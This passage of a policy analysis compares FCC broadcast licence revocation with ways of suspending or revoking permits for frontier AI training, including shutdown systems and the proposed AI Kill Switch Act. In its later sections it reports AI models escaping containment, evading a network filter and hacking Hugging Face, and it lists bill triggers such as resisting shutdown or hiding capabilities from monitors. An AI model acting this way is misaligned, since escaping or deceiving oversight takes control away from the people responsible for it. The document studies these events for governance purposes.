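2. **Security of the weights.** Officials can test specific controls, such as a limit on outgoing traffic. A general duty to keep the weights secure would be much vaguer, and a breach could go unnoticed.
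3. **Required evaluations.** Whether a test took place has a definite answer, like whether a station filed its quarterly list. Whether the test was good enough does not.
4. **Human oversight.** Officials can check approvals and permissions, but "meaningful" oversight would be as open to argument as service to the community, and there is no audience to complain when it is missing.
5. **Capability growth.** Nobody has an agreed unit for capability in general, so officials would have to choose the tests, and in doing so would largely decide who had broken the rule.

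People worry about frontier models because of their capabilities. But if CAISI could choose whether to limit capabilities or inputs, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, and had to prove a breach in court, it would probably limit inputs.

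## How a licence is revoked, and how often it has happened

Even after proving a breach, the FCC still has to choose a sanction and follow the procedure for it, and ending a station's right to broadcast usually takes years. Training a frontier model may take about 100 days, so an AI regulator that copied these procedures could still be preparing its case when the developer finished training.

### The FCC's sanctions

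From mildest to most severe, the FCC has six main options:

1. An admonishment is a written rebuke. The station pays nothing, but the FCC can cite the rebuke if the station offends again.
2. A forfeiture is a fine. The FCC sends a notice saying how much it thinks the station owes and why, considers the station's written reply, and then issues an order.
3. A consent decree is a settlement. The station usually pays an agreed sum and promises to change its procedures, and the FCC closes the investigation.
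4. A short renewal puts the station on probation. Instead of the usual eight years, the FCC might renew the licence for one or two.
5. Non-renewal ends the station's right to broadcast when its current term runs out.
6. Revocation ends that right during the term.

Bittner's *Broadcast Law and Regulation* (1982) lists the FCC's powers in much the same sequence but adds cease-and-desist orders, which require a station to stop a particular practice. Congress mandates the same notice and hearing for these orders as for revocation, so they are no faster, even though they seem the obvious tool for a training run that has broken its permit.

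### Revocation under section 312

Section 312 of the Communications Act, reproduced in Justia's *47 U.S.C. § 312* (2020), gives seven grounds for revoking a licence. They include knowingly making false statements to get the licence, wilfully or repeatedly failing to operate as it requires, wilfully or repeatedly breaking the Act or the FCC's rules, and disobeying a cease-and-desist order. The FCC may also revoke a licence if the holder breaks federal criminal laws on broadcast lotteries, fraud or obscenity, or refuses to give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime.

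The last and broadest ground lets the FCC revoke a licence because of anything it learns that would have justified refusing the original application. An AI statute with the same clause would let officials withdraw a permit without proving a breach, for example if a half-trained model turned out to be far more capable than the developer had predicted.

Congress also defined "willful" and "repeated" broadly. An act is wilful if the licensee meant to do it, even if it did not know the act broke a rule. An act is repeated if it happens more than once or continues for more than a day. Under these definitions, a developer that knowingly ran 40,000 chips under a permit for 29,000 would have acted wilfully even if it had misread the permit, and by the third day the violation would also count as repeated.

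Before a federal agency starts proceedings to withdraw a licence, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to tell the holder in writing what the problem is and give the holder a chance to fix it. The agency can skip this step if the breach was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

For AI permits, the exceptions to the warning requirement would probably matter more than the requirement itself. A station can retune a transmitter that has drifted off frequency, but a developer that has already used more computation than its permit allows can only stop using more. Officials would want to skip the warning by citing wilfulness or safety. The developer could reply that section 312's broad definition of "willful" applies only to that section, and that an honest mistake about a compute limit deserves a warning first.

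Next, the FCC serves an order to show cause, which lists the issues and calls the licensee to a hearing. The hearing must be at least 30 days after the licensee receives the order, but the FCC can set an earlier date if safety of life or property is involved. Even then, it cannot revoke the licence first and hold the hearing afterwards.

An administrative law judge, an FCC official who hears evidence much as a court would, normally conducts the hearing. The FCC must present its evidence first and carries the burden of proof. If it revokes the licence, it must give its findings and reasons in writing and state when the revocation takes effect. The licensee can ask the commissioners to review a decision they did not make themselves, and can then appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

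A federal judge can also revoke the licence of a company found guilty of breaking the antitrust laws, according to govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*. If a station transmits nothing for 12 months in a row, its licence expires automatically, although the FCC may reinstate it out of fairness.

### Renewal hearings, and who stays on the air

In a renewal hearing, the station must prove that another term would serve the public interest, though Congress has made that easier since 1996. The FCC placed this burden on KAYE, a station in Puyallup, Washington, when community groups and the Anti-Defamation League objected to its renewal. About two years later, the hearing examiner dismissed KAYE's application because the station had failed to pursue it.

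That is a large advantage for the government, and it explains why many of the best-known "revocations" were refusals to renew. But *47 U.S.C.A. § 307*, as printed on omb.report, requires the FCC to keep the old licence in effect until it has held any hearing and the courts have finished with the case. A station can therefore go on broadcasting for years after its term was due to end.

The courts have tolerated long delays. In the 1980s the FCC spent five years considering whether a television station's obscene programmes should affect the renewal of its licence. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit called the delay undesirably long but refused to order a decision.

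Licensees have a strong incentive to prolong cases. New York's WPIX faced a rival applicant for its channel from 1969, but it stayed on the air and kept its advertising revenue while the case continued. By early 1973 the hearing had produced 15,000 pages of testimony from 53 witnesses and another 10,000 pages of exhibits. These figures come from a *TV Guide* article that the White House's Office of Telecommunications Policy (1973) reprinted in a briefing book on renewals. The article guessed that WPIX had spent more than $1 million. The rival had spent $300,000, and its president complained that the station kept petitioning to add new issues.

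An AI developer would have the same incentive to delay revocation but would need much less time, because it would only have to finish the training run, whereas a station benefits from delay only while it keeps broadcasting.

### How rare losses are

The FCC grants nearly all renewals. The Office of Telecommunications Policy estimated in 1973 that the FCC handled about 2,700 renewal applications a year and had about 140 on hold. It also profiled nine contested renewals, which were among the most serious disputes of the period. By March 1973 the owners had lost three of these cases, an examiner had dismissed the application from the station KAYE, the FCC had renewed two licences, and three cases were unresolved.

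Licence losses connected with news coverage are even rarer. The academic Chad Raphael studied complaints of news distortion from 1969 to 1999 and found five cases in which distortion contributed to action against a licence. Two ended in short renewals and three in the loss of the licence. Over the same period, the number of licensed radio stations grew from about 6,750 to more than 12,600.

Far more stations close because their owners give up than because their licences are revoked. Venta (2024), in *FCC Report 4/7*, a column for the trade site RadioInsight, listed four owners who had just handed back licences, including a high school with a ten-watt station. By the site's running count, there were 61 fewer AM stations at the end of 2024 than a year earlier. That is many times the number of stations in the revocation cases described below.

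The threat of losing a licence may influence broadcasters even if few have lost one. In the early 1970s, the general manager of ABC's San Francisco station and his staff spent more than half their time, and four or five nights a week, meeting community groups to avoid a challenge. Capital Cities Broadcasting, which wanted quick approval to buy three stations, set aside $1 million over three years for programmes that local minority committees would propose.

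These broadcasters feared the hearing at least as much as the verdict. A challenge could cost a station more than $1 million in legal fees or delay a sale for years. A frontier developer probably would not feel the same pressure, because $1 million is trivial beside the cost of a large training run, and a hearing would do the developer little other harm if the run could continue in the meantime.

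### The main cases

The FRC acted faster than its successor, the FCC. In 1930 it refused to renew the licence of KFKB in Milford, Kansas, where John Brinkley prescribed medicines over the air to listeners he had never examined. Druggists who sold the medicines paid him a share. The D.C. Court of Appeals upheld the refusal about eight months later, in February 1931. The court reasoned that the FRC had not censored Brinkley, because it had considered only his past use of the station.

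The FRC applied the same reasoning in 1931 when it refused to renew the licence of KGEF, the Reverend Robert Shuler's station in Los Angeles, which was licensed to Trinity Methodist Church. Shuler had used it to attack judges, city officials, Catholics and Jews. The court upheld the refusal in 1932. Revolutions in Communication's *Early Regulations* contrasts the two men, describing Shuler as a genuine minister who was "nothing more than a public irritant".

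The D.C. Circuit had to force the FCC to act against WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi. The United Church of Christ and local Black leaders complained that the station discriminated in its coverage of race and in whom it allowed on the air. In May 1965 the FCC gave WLBT a one-year renewal and refused to let the church take part in the renewal proceeding. The court overruled the FCC the following March, in the case that produced the best-known account of the broadcaster as public trustee. After a hearing, the FCC renewed the licence again. In June 1969 the court threw out that renewal and told the FCC to invite other applicants. An interim operator replaced the old owner, and in 1973 the FCC was still deciding who should have the permanent licence.

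**WHDH**, a Boston television station owned by the *Herald-Traveler* newspaper, went on the air in 1957. The next year a court ordered the FCC to reconsider the station's licence because one of its principals had held private talks with the FCC's chairman. In January 1969 the FCC gave the channel to a rival, although its own examiner had recommended renewing WHDH's licence. *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal, 1971-1974* gives the vote as three to one.

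The WHDH decision alarmed the industry because the FCC gave the station no credit for a past record it considered average. The FCC soon described the case as unique and tried to limit the ruling to stations with a similar history of private contacts. WHDH lost its appeals and went off the air on 19 March 1972, more than three years after the decision, and the newspaper closed too. Dean Burch, who had since become the FCC's chairman, voted for the final order but called the result an "unconscionable injustice".

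In 1975 the FCC refused to renew the licences of the Star Stations, five radio stations owned by Don Burden, after finding that he had used their newscasts to help Senate candidates he favoured and had deceived the FCC and his advertisers. The stations closed in September 1976, which was quick for such a case at the time.

RKO General, a subsidiary of General Tire, fought longest to keep its licences. A rival applied for its Los Angeles television channel in 1965, and others applied for its Boston channel in 1969. In 1980 the FCC voted to take away both licences and the one for RKO's New York television station, partly because of misconduct by General Tire. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the Boston decision, finding that RKO had not been candid with the FCC about an investigation of General Tire. Congress then passed a law that let RKO keep the New York channel by moving it to New Jersey, which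 had no commercial VHF station. In 1987 an FCC judge found RKO unfit to hold its remaining licences, but the FCC let it settle with its challengers and sell most of the stations.

The most recent full example of a revocation is WQZS, a small FM station in Meyersdale, Pennsylvania. Its owner, Roger Wahl, pleaded guilty in July 2020 to secretly photographing a woman in her home, impersonating her on a dating site and sending the pictures to at least one man, whom he invited to have sex with her. According to the FCC's *Order on Review* (2024), he also deleted evidence after learning of the police investigation.

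None of these crimes concerned what the station broadcast. The FCC relied on its power to revoke a licence over facts that would have justified refusing an original application. After considering how deliberate, recent, frequent and serious the misconduct was, it concluded that Wahl lacked the character to hold a licence. It opened the case in October 2021 with a *Hearing Designation Order, Order to Show Cause* (2021). The judge soon terminated the proceeding, rescinded that decision in December with a *Rescission of Termination Order* (2021), and ended the case for good in August 2022 because Wahl repeatedly failed to answer requests for evidence.

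Wahl then argued that the FCC had not met its burden of proof. The FCC replied that the burden applied only in the hearing he had forfeited. It revoked the licence in April 2023 and rejected his request for review in April 2024. He stopped broadcasting only after that, having stayed on the air through about two and a half years of proceedings while offering little defence.

### Whether revocation is still a live threat

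Daniel Suhr, a lawyer who heads the Center for American Rights, thinks broadcasters should take these cases seriously. In *Broadcast License Revocation Fact Check*, he disputes the claim that the FCC has no precedent for revoking a licence over news coverage. That claim spread among broadcasters after the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, posted on X. Suhr's best example is Star Stations, where Burden told his staff to run only positive news about Mark Hatfield, a 1966 Senate candidate, and only negative news about his opponent. Suhr points out that the FCC punished the slant without finding that the reports were false.

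He cites two other cases. In 1949 the FCC considered whether KMPC's owner had ordered staff to slant the news against Democrats and other people he disliked, but the owner died before it decided. In 1985 the FCC's Review Board condemned a Nevada station owner, who was also a state senator, for falsely accusing a candidate on air of bouncing a cheque. One Board member wrote that the owner should lose his licence if he did it again.

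By contrast, industry observers and community groups may call revocation "a toothless bear that rarely attacks anymore", according to the law firm Foster Garvey.

Precedents exist, as Suhr says, but they are weaker than he suggests. None of his examples shows a station losing its licence for slanted news alone. The KMPC case never reached a decision, and the 1985 ruling came from a subordinate board, which warned about future conduct. In Star Stations, the slanted news accompanied other serious misconduct, and Raphael found the same pattern elsewhere.

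Revocation is a much more realistic threat in cases of lying, crime and hidden ownership. In 2023 the FCC opened one hearing to consider revocation, a cease-and-desist order and fines against Hispanic Christian Community Network, a religious broadcaster, and others. During the case, the holder of seven low-power television licences gave them up, and a Mexican citizen who could not legally hold them admitted he had continued to control the stations. The FCC also denied WHBI's 1969 renewal application for technical violations and what Judge Bazelon's opinion in *Cosmopolitan Broadcasting Corporation* called "a virtual abandonment of licensee responsibility". The owner was still fighting that decision in 1978.

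But the FCC does not always win. In March 2022 it tried to revoke the licence of WJBE, a small station in Powell, Tennessee, because its owner had a conviction for filing a false tax return. Eighteen months later, in the FCC's *Initial Decision* (2023), the judge let him keep it.

The FCC's experience with dishonest licensees suggests that regulators could withdraw an AI permit from a developer that falsified its logs or hid a data centre, and defend the decision without having to say how dangerous the model was. They would have more trouble enforcing a vague duty, such as "meaningful" human oversight, for the same reason that the FCC has trouble regulating programming.

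### Fines after the Jarkesy ruling

If revocation is slow, a regulator might prefer to fine the developer heavily. But the Supreme Court has recently made heavy fines slower to impose too, or at least clarified how slow the process already was.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud through its in-house judges. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most suits over money, and the SEC could collect its penalties without a jury deciding the facts. Mobile phone companies soon made the same argument against the FCC, which had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data.

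In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026, reasoning that an FCC fine has little force on its own. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a company need not pay such a fine. The FCC cannot seize the company's assets, charge interest or punish it for ignoring the order. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years. "[T]he jury gets the last word", Roberts wrote, and the department must prove the whole case again without relying on the FCC's findings.

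A company can also pay the fine and appeal, as AT&T and Verizon did, but the appeal is then decided by judges without a jury, and the judges defer to the FCC's findings of fact. Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about the Constitution but would have returned the companies' money because they had believed they had to pay.

Some people had already left FCC fines unpaid. One of them, an operator in North Miami, has broadcast without a licence since at least 2012, according to Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect*. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) says more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to be sued, though a trial is expensive and may damage a company's reputation.

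An AI regulator could copy the FCC's system and be fairly confident that it was constitutional. But if Congress applied the minimum fine in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, $1 million a day, to training without a valid permit, an 80-day violation would cost the developer $80 million, or 8 per cent of the price of a billion-dollar run. The developer would owe nothing until a jury agreed. The process can also take years. In the mobile carriers' case, news reports revealed the problem in 2018, the FCC proposed the fines in 2020 and imposed them in 2024, and the Court ruled in 2026.

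The decision to sue would also belong to the Justice Department. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) calls this choice "the practical gateway to enforcement" in contested cases. It adds that the FCC usually has only a year to act on a violation, so it is under pressure to finish major cases quickly. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could let an agency bring its own lawsuits, or let a company choose between the agency's judges and a federal court. Either change would help an AI regulator, but a developer that insisted on a jury would still not face a binding fine in the middle of a training run.

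If a company hasn't paid an FCC fine and no court has ruled on it, the FCC may not hold the fine against the company in later proceedings, although it can try to prove the underlying facts again. Under the same rule, an AI regulator could not refuse a developer's next permit just because the developer had ignored a fine.

Neither ruling requires a jury trial before an agency revokes a licence, because revocation does not take money from the holder as a penalty. This is an argument for permits, since a regulator could revoke one itself, after a hearing and subject to appeal, without first winning a jury trial.

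### A breach on day 20

Suppose a developer has a permit for a 100-day run on 29,000 chips, and on day 20 it adds another 11,000 chips without permission. Suppose also that officials find out, decide that the breach is wilful, skip the warning and serve an order to show cause, all on the same day. No real agency is that fast, and the FCC took 15 months to open its case against Wahl after he pleaded guilty.

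The table shows the stages of the case under section 312. The second column gives the shortest time the ordinary 30-day notice allows, and the other columns use the intervals from the WQZS and WJBE cases.

| Step | Legal minimum | At WQZS's pace | At WJBE's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to show cause | Day 20 | Day 20 | Day 20 |
| Earliest hearing date | Day 50 | Day 50 | Day 50 |
| Training run ends as planned | Day 100 | Day 100 | Day 100 |
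| Judge finishes with the case | Day 50 | Day 307 | Day 562 |
| Agency revokes the permit | Day 50 | Day 560 | — |
| Agency rejects the request for review | — | Day 917 | — |

Revocation takes the legal minimum time only if officials hold the hearing, write their findings and revoke the permit in a single day. Even then the developer would have completed half the run, or more with the extra chips. At WQZS's pace, the revocation would come 460 days after the run ended, long enough for four more runs of the same length. By day 917 the developer could have finished eight.

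Those estimates are probably too optimistic. Wahl barely contested his case, and WJBE was one small station. A frontier developer could hire as many lawyers as RKO did, and the evidence would be more complicated. For instance, it could dispute whether the additional chips were training the model or serving customers, and demand that the regulator's experts explain how they knew.

The safety exception could bring the hearing forward to day 25 if officials gave five days' notice because the model might endanger lives. But they would still have to finish the hearing before revoking the permit, and section 312 does not require the developer to stop in the meantime.

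### Suspending first and holding the hearing afterwards

Congress could fix much of this by letting the regulator suspend a permit immediately and hold the hearing soon afterwards. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt dangerous models would serve the same purpose. The constitutional question is how long the regulator can make the developer wait for that hearing.

The closest Supreme Court case concerns John Barchi, a harness racing trainer in New York. In 1976 one of his horses tested positive for a stimulant after a race, and state officials suspended his licence for 15 days without a hearing. Barchi said he had not drugged the horse and did not know who had.

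In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court held that the state could suspend the trainer before a full hearing. The laboratory result gave officials good reason to suspect him, he had been able to respond informally, and the state had a strong interest in honest racing. But the Court found the suspension unconstitutional because New York's law set no deadline for the hearing and allowed officials up to 30 days afterwards to decide. A trainer could therefore serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on whether he deserved it.

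The Court protected Barchi because New York could take his licence only for misconduct, which gave him a property interest in it. An AI permit that officials could withdraw only for specified reasons would probably give its holder the same protection. A developer that had waived any right to compensation could still be entitled to a prompt hearing, much as broadcasters kept a claim to fair treatment after losing their claims to frequencies.

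"Prompt" can mean within months rather than days. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court upheld a law that let bank regulators suspend an official charged with a serious crime and take up to 90 days to hear him and decide, though in that case a grand jury had already found grounds for the charge. A 90-day suspension of a 100-day training run would be close to a final decision, so a court might well expect an AI regulator to move faster.

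Congress has written faster rules for aviation. When the Federal Aviation Administration declares an emergency, it can ground a pilot or an airline at once. The pilot or airline then has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether an emergency exists, and the Board has five days to rule on that question. It must decide the full appeal within 60 days.

Under a similar procedure for AI, officials in the imagined case could suspend the permit on day 21, open a hearing on day 26 and decide by day 36. If the developer had broken the terms of its permit, the training run would have stopped about a fifth of the way through, instead of finishing hundreds of days before the verdict.

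If officials were wrong, the developer could restart from its last saved copy of the weights, having lost 15 days. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, leaving the permitted 29,000 chips idle for that time would waste about $21 million. The developer could recover some of this by using the chips for other work, but it might also fall behind a competitor. Such an expensive mistake is a good reason to require strong evidence before a suspension and a decision soon after it.

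Officials based Barchi's suspension on a laboratory test. The best equivalent in AI would be similarly concrete evidence, such as a chip count above the permit's limit or a missing log. A disputed judgement that a half-trained model seemed too capable would be much weaker support for stopping a run without a hearing, even though the situation might be more dangerous.

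## What stops when a permit is withdrawn

When a station loses its licence, its broadcasts stop and the regulator can give the frequency to someone else. In the Nelson Brothers case, the station in Gary took over the frequency of the two Chicago stations that the FRC had deleted. A developer that loses a training permit has to stop training, but it keeps its weights, staff, methods and chips. It can also keep using and selling its earlier models unless another rule forbids it. Its competitors might gain some customers, but they don't gain an equivalent of the vacant frequency, because they could already train without waiting for anyone else to stop.

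To stop more than the training, officials need a separate power over each thing the developer might do with what it has already produced. The table lists what they could order, and no single federal statute covers all five rows.

| Stage | Possible order | Who would carry it out | Can officials reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run in progress | Stop the run and save its state | The developer, or the cloud provider that rents it the chips | Yes, from the last saved copy |
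| Saved weights from an unfinished run | Seal or delete them | The developer, with an auditor checking | Sealing, yes; deletion, only by training again |
| Finished model in internal use | Cut off access for staff and AI agents | The developer | Yes |
| Model served to customers | Close access for some or all users | The developer and any cloud company that resells the model | Yes, though customers may have left |
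| Published weights | Remove them from download sites | The sites | They can restore the download, but the removal never reached existing copies |

### A run in progress

Whoever controls the chips can stop a training run, though not always promptly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model being trained on tasks that involved searching for information found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most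 capable models until 1 October while it traced the cause and added two independent blocks.

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company now has a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports that the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, and the software running the model then refuses the job's next request for output if the job no longer has permission. The delay arises because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them on every request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests.

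That default would suit a permit regulator, since a station without a licence is in the same position. But the system works by cutting off a model's output. This would directly stop reinforcement learning, which needs that output, but probably not pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from existing text and generates nothing. A developer would have to stop a pretraining run through its ordinary job controls. Either method takes seconds or hours to stop training, while an FCC-style hearing takes months or years.

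OpenAI has also accepted, at least in principle, that training should need permission to continue. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published while its training was paused, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It did not propose that a government should judge the documentation.

### Saved weights and deletion orders

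Developers save copies of the weights throughout a run so that they do not lose all their work if hardware fails. An unfinished model may already be useful, and the developer could resume training it elsewhere, tune it into a product or sell it to a company that still has a permit. An order that covered only the run would not prevent any of these.

Officials could order the developer to seal its copies of the model, for instance by encrypting them and leaving the key with an auditor or a court. If the developer won its appeal, it would get the key back and could resume training. Ordering deletion would be harsher, though developers sometimes abandon a run by choice. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that escaped in September and planned a new run with more work on alignment.

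The nearest American precedent for compulsory deletion comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. The FTC later obtained similar terms from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

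In these cases, deletion took away what the company had gained by breaking the rules. The same reasoning would cover a model that a developer trained without a permit, or with more computation than its permit allowed. It applies much less well to a model trained lawfully before the developer lost its permit, and that developer would also have the strongest claim for compensation. All three companies settled, so no judge had to rule on a contested deletion order.

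A deletion order also relies on the company to find its own copies. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, and one surviving copy would defeat the order. Since officials cannot undo a mistaken deletion, sealing looks like the better default, with deletion reserved for developers that trained illegally or that nobody trusts to keep the model sealed.

### Models already in use

Only the developer can cut off a model that its own staff are using, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had done so. Cutting off internal access is feasible, though. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model built for long tasks, then paused access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed.

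Withdrawing a training permit would stop the developer from training a successor model, but its researchers and AI agents could keep preparing to resume training once the permit was restored, or publish what they learned.

The export controls of June 2026 show how withdrawing permission can affect a model served to customers. They barred only foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, but Anthropic suspended access for everybody because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month and Anthropic restored the models. Such an order can therefore work quickly and be undone, but a partial ban can become a total one if the company cannot apply it selectively.

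### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9917 and its status as in committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A company has to comply if it runs such a system, offers it to others online and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would update these definitions every year.

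Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider milder responses to credible risk, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", a term that echoes *Deployment corrections* (2023). That paper, on handling models that prove dangerous after release, advised developers to keep control over access to their models.

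The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a lesser step after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and finding that one of these incidents had occurred:

- A model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
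- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal nobody intended, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and activity data, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance by audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. The Secretary would have five days to answer a reconsideration request, and silence would count as a refusal. The request would not suspend the order.

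This is the reverse of FCC revocation, in which the station keeps broadcasting until the dispute is resolved. It is also faster than any FCC procedure. However, the bill guarantees only a decision within five days, not a hearing, and a court that followed *Barry v. Barchi* might find that inadequate. Fines could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million for other violations. After *Jarkesy*, the department would probably have to convince a jury before it could collect them. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which may be the more useful threat.

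Because the company must keep the weights, officials could reverse a shutdown they came to regret. But the bill would leave gaps in enforcing a training permit. Officials could act only after an incident, so they could not issue an order against a developer that had merely exceeded its compute limit. A developer with no product on the market would fall below the revenue threshold, however powerful its model. And an order to stop output might not cover a pretraining run.

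The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not cover the incident its sponsors cited. Officials would have replied that the test ended when the models got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing done "in a controlled environment". Congress should add one sentence saying whether the exclusion still applies after a model gets out of a test.

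### What the voluntary pauses cost

The 2026 pauses are the best evidence of what a halt costs a large developer. OpenAI announced its first pause in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. It describes "great cost and delays" to OpenAI's research but gives no total. Monitoring the models more closely took extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models used to produce output.

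*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that during the September pause OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The company survived both pauses and was training again within weeks.

Anthropic's halt was longer but less sweeping. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors were not alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent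 in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough" and argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Anthropic's delay is much narrower, since it holds up only the pretraining of one company's next model.

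Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study a different measure, a compulsory wait before a company uses each new AI system for its own AI research. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They found that the effect was modest because researchers keep using the best system already in use, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on guesses about how much AI will speed up AI research, so I would not rely on the exact number of days.

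The mechanism is still plausible, and it applies to a withdrawn permit. Unless officials also restrict internal use of existing models, withdrawal only stops the developer from training its next one.

A compulsory halt would also be harder to run than these voluntary ones, because a developer that lost its permit would have a strong reason to cheat, especially while its competitors carried on. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own timing, so they had no reason to. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

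### Moving abroad, and developers who were never here

Broadcasters soon found that they could get around losing a US licence by transmitting from abroad. After the FRC took John Brinkley's Kansas station off the air, he built a far more powerful one in Villa Acuña, Mexico, just across the border from Texas, and kept selling his cures to American listeners. Congress could not revoke a Mexican licence, so in the Communications Act of 1934 it barred anyone from sending programmes from an American studio to a foreign station for broadcast back into the United States without the FCC's permission. Brinkley got around the ban by sending recordings across the border. Mexico closed the station only in 1941, after the two countries had agreed on how to share frequencies.

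An AI developer that lost its permit could resume the training run in another country. Moving its hardware there would be hard, because a large cluster needs tens of megawatts of power and the chips may need an export licence. But the model's weights are easy to move, so the developer could rent chips abroad and send the last saved copy of the weights there. Congress could prevent much of this by applying the permit rule to American companies and their subsidiaries wherever they train, since most would not give up their American customers and staff to escape it.

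Withdrawing a permit does not stop foreign developers, who have no American permit to lose. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a company barred for longer could return to find Chinese models ahead of its own. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an agreement with China. *How to pace the US frontier*, by his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, suggests, though, that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation. Withdrawing one company's permit makes most sense when that company is unusually careless. If any frontier training run would produce something dangerous, a competitor will probably produce it a few months later.

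Regulators would have even less control over published weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. Officials could bar American cloud companies from offering a banned model, which would deter businesses more than criminals. The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover a company that only publishes weights, because it applies to those that provide a model through a hosted service or something similar. Ted Lieu's own argument for passing the bill in 2026 concerned "advanced closed-weight models" (Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

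### Closing a company that others depend on

When WLBT's owner lost its licence, an interim operator kept the Jackson channel on the air. Officials could arrange this because they had the power to reassign the frequency. They could not give a developer's model weights to an interim operator without taking the developer's property. Without an interim operator, businesses and government agencies that had built systems around the model would have to switch to another and retest those systems, and the new supplier might not have enough chips to serve them.

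Officials would hesitate to shut down a frontier developer completely because the country has only five to ten of them. Dependence on American models abroad adds to the pressure against a shutdown. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that other governments were growing wary of Washington's control over models they use, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

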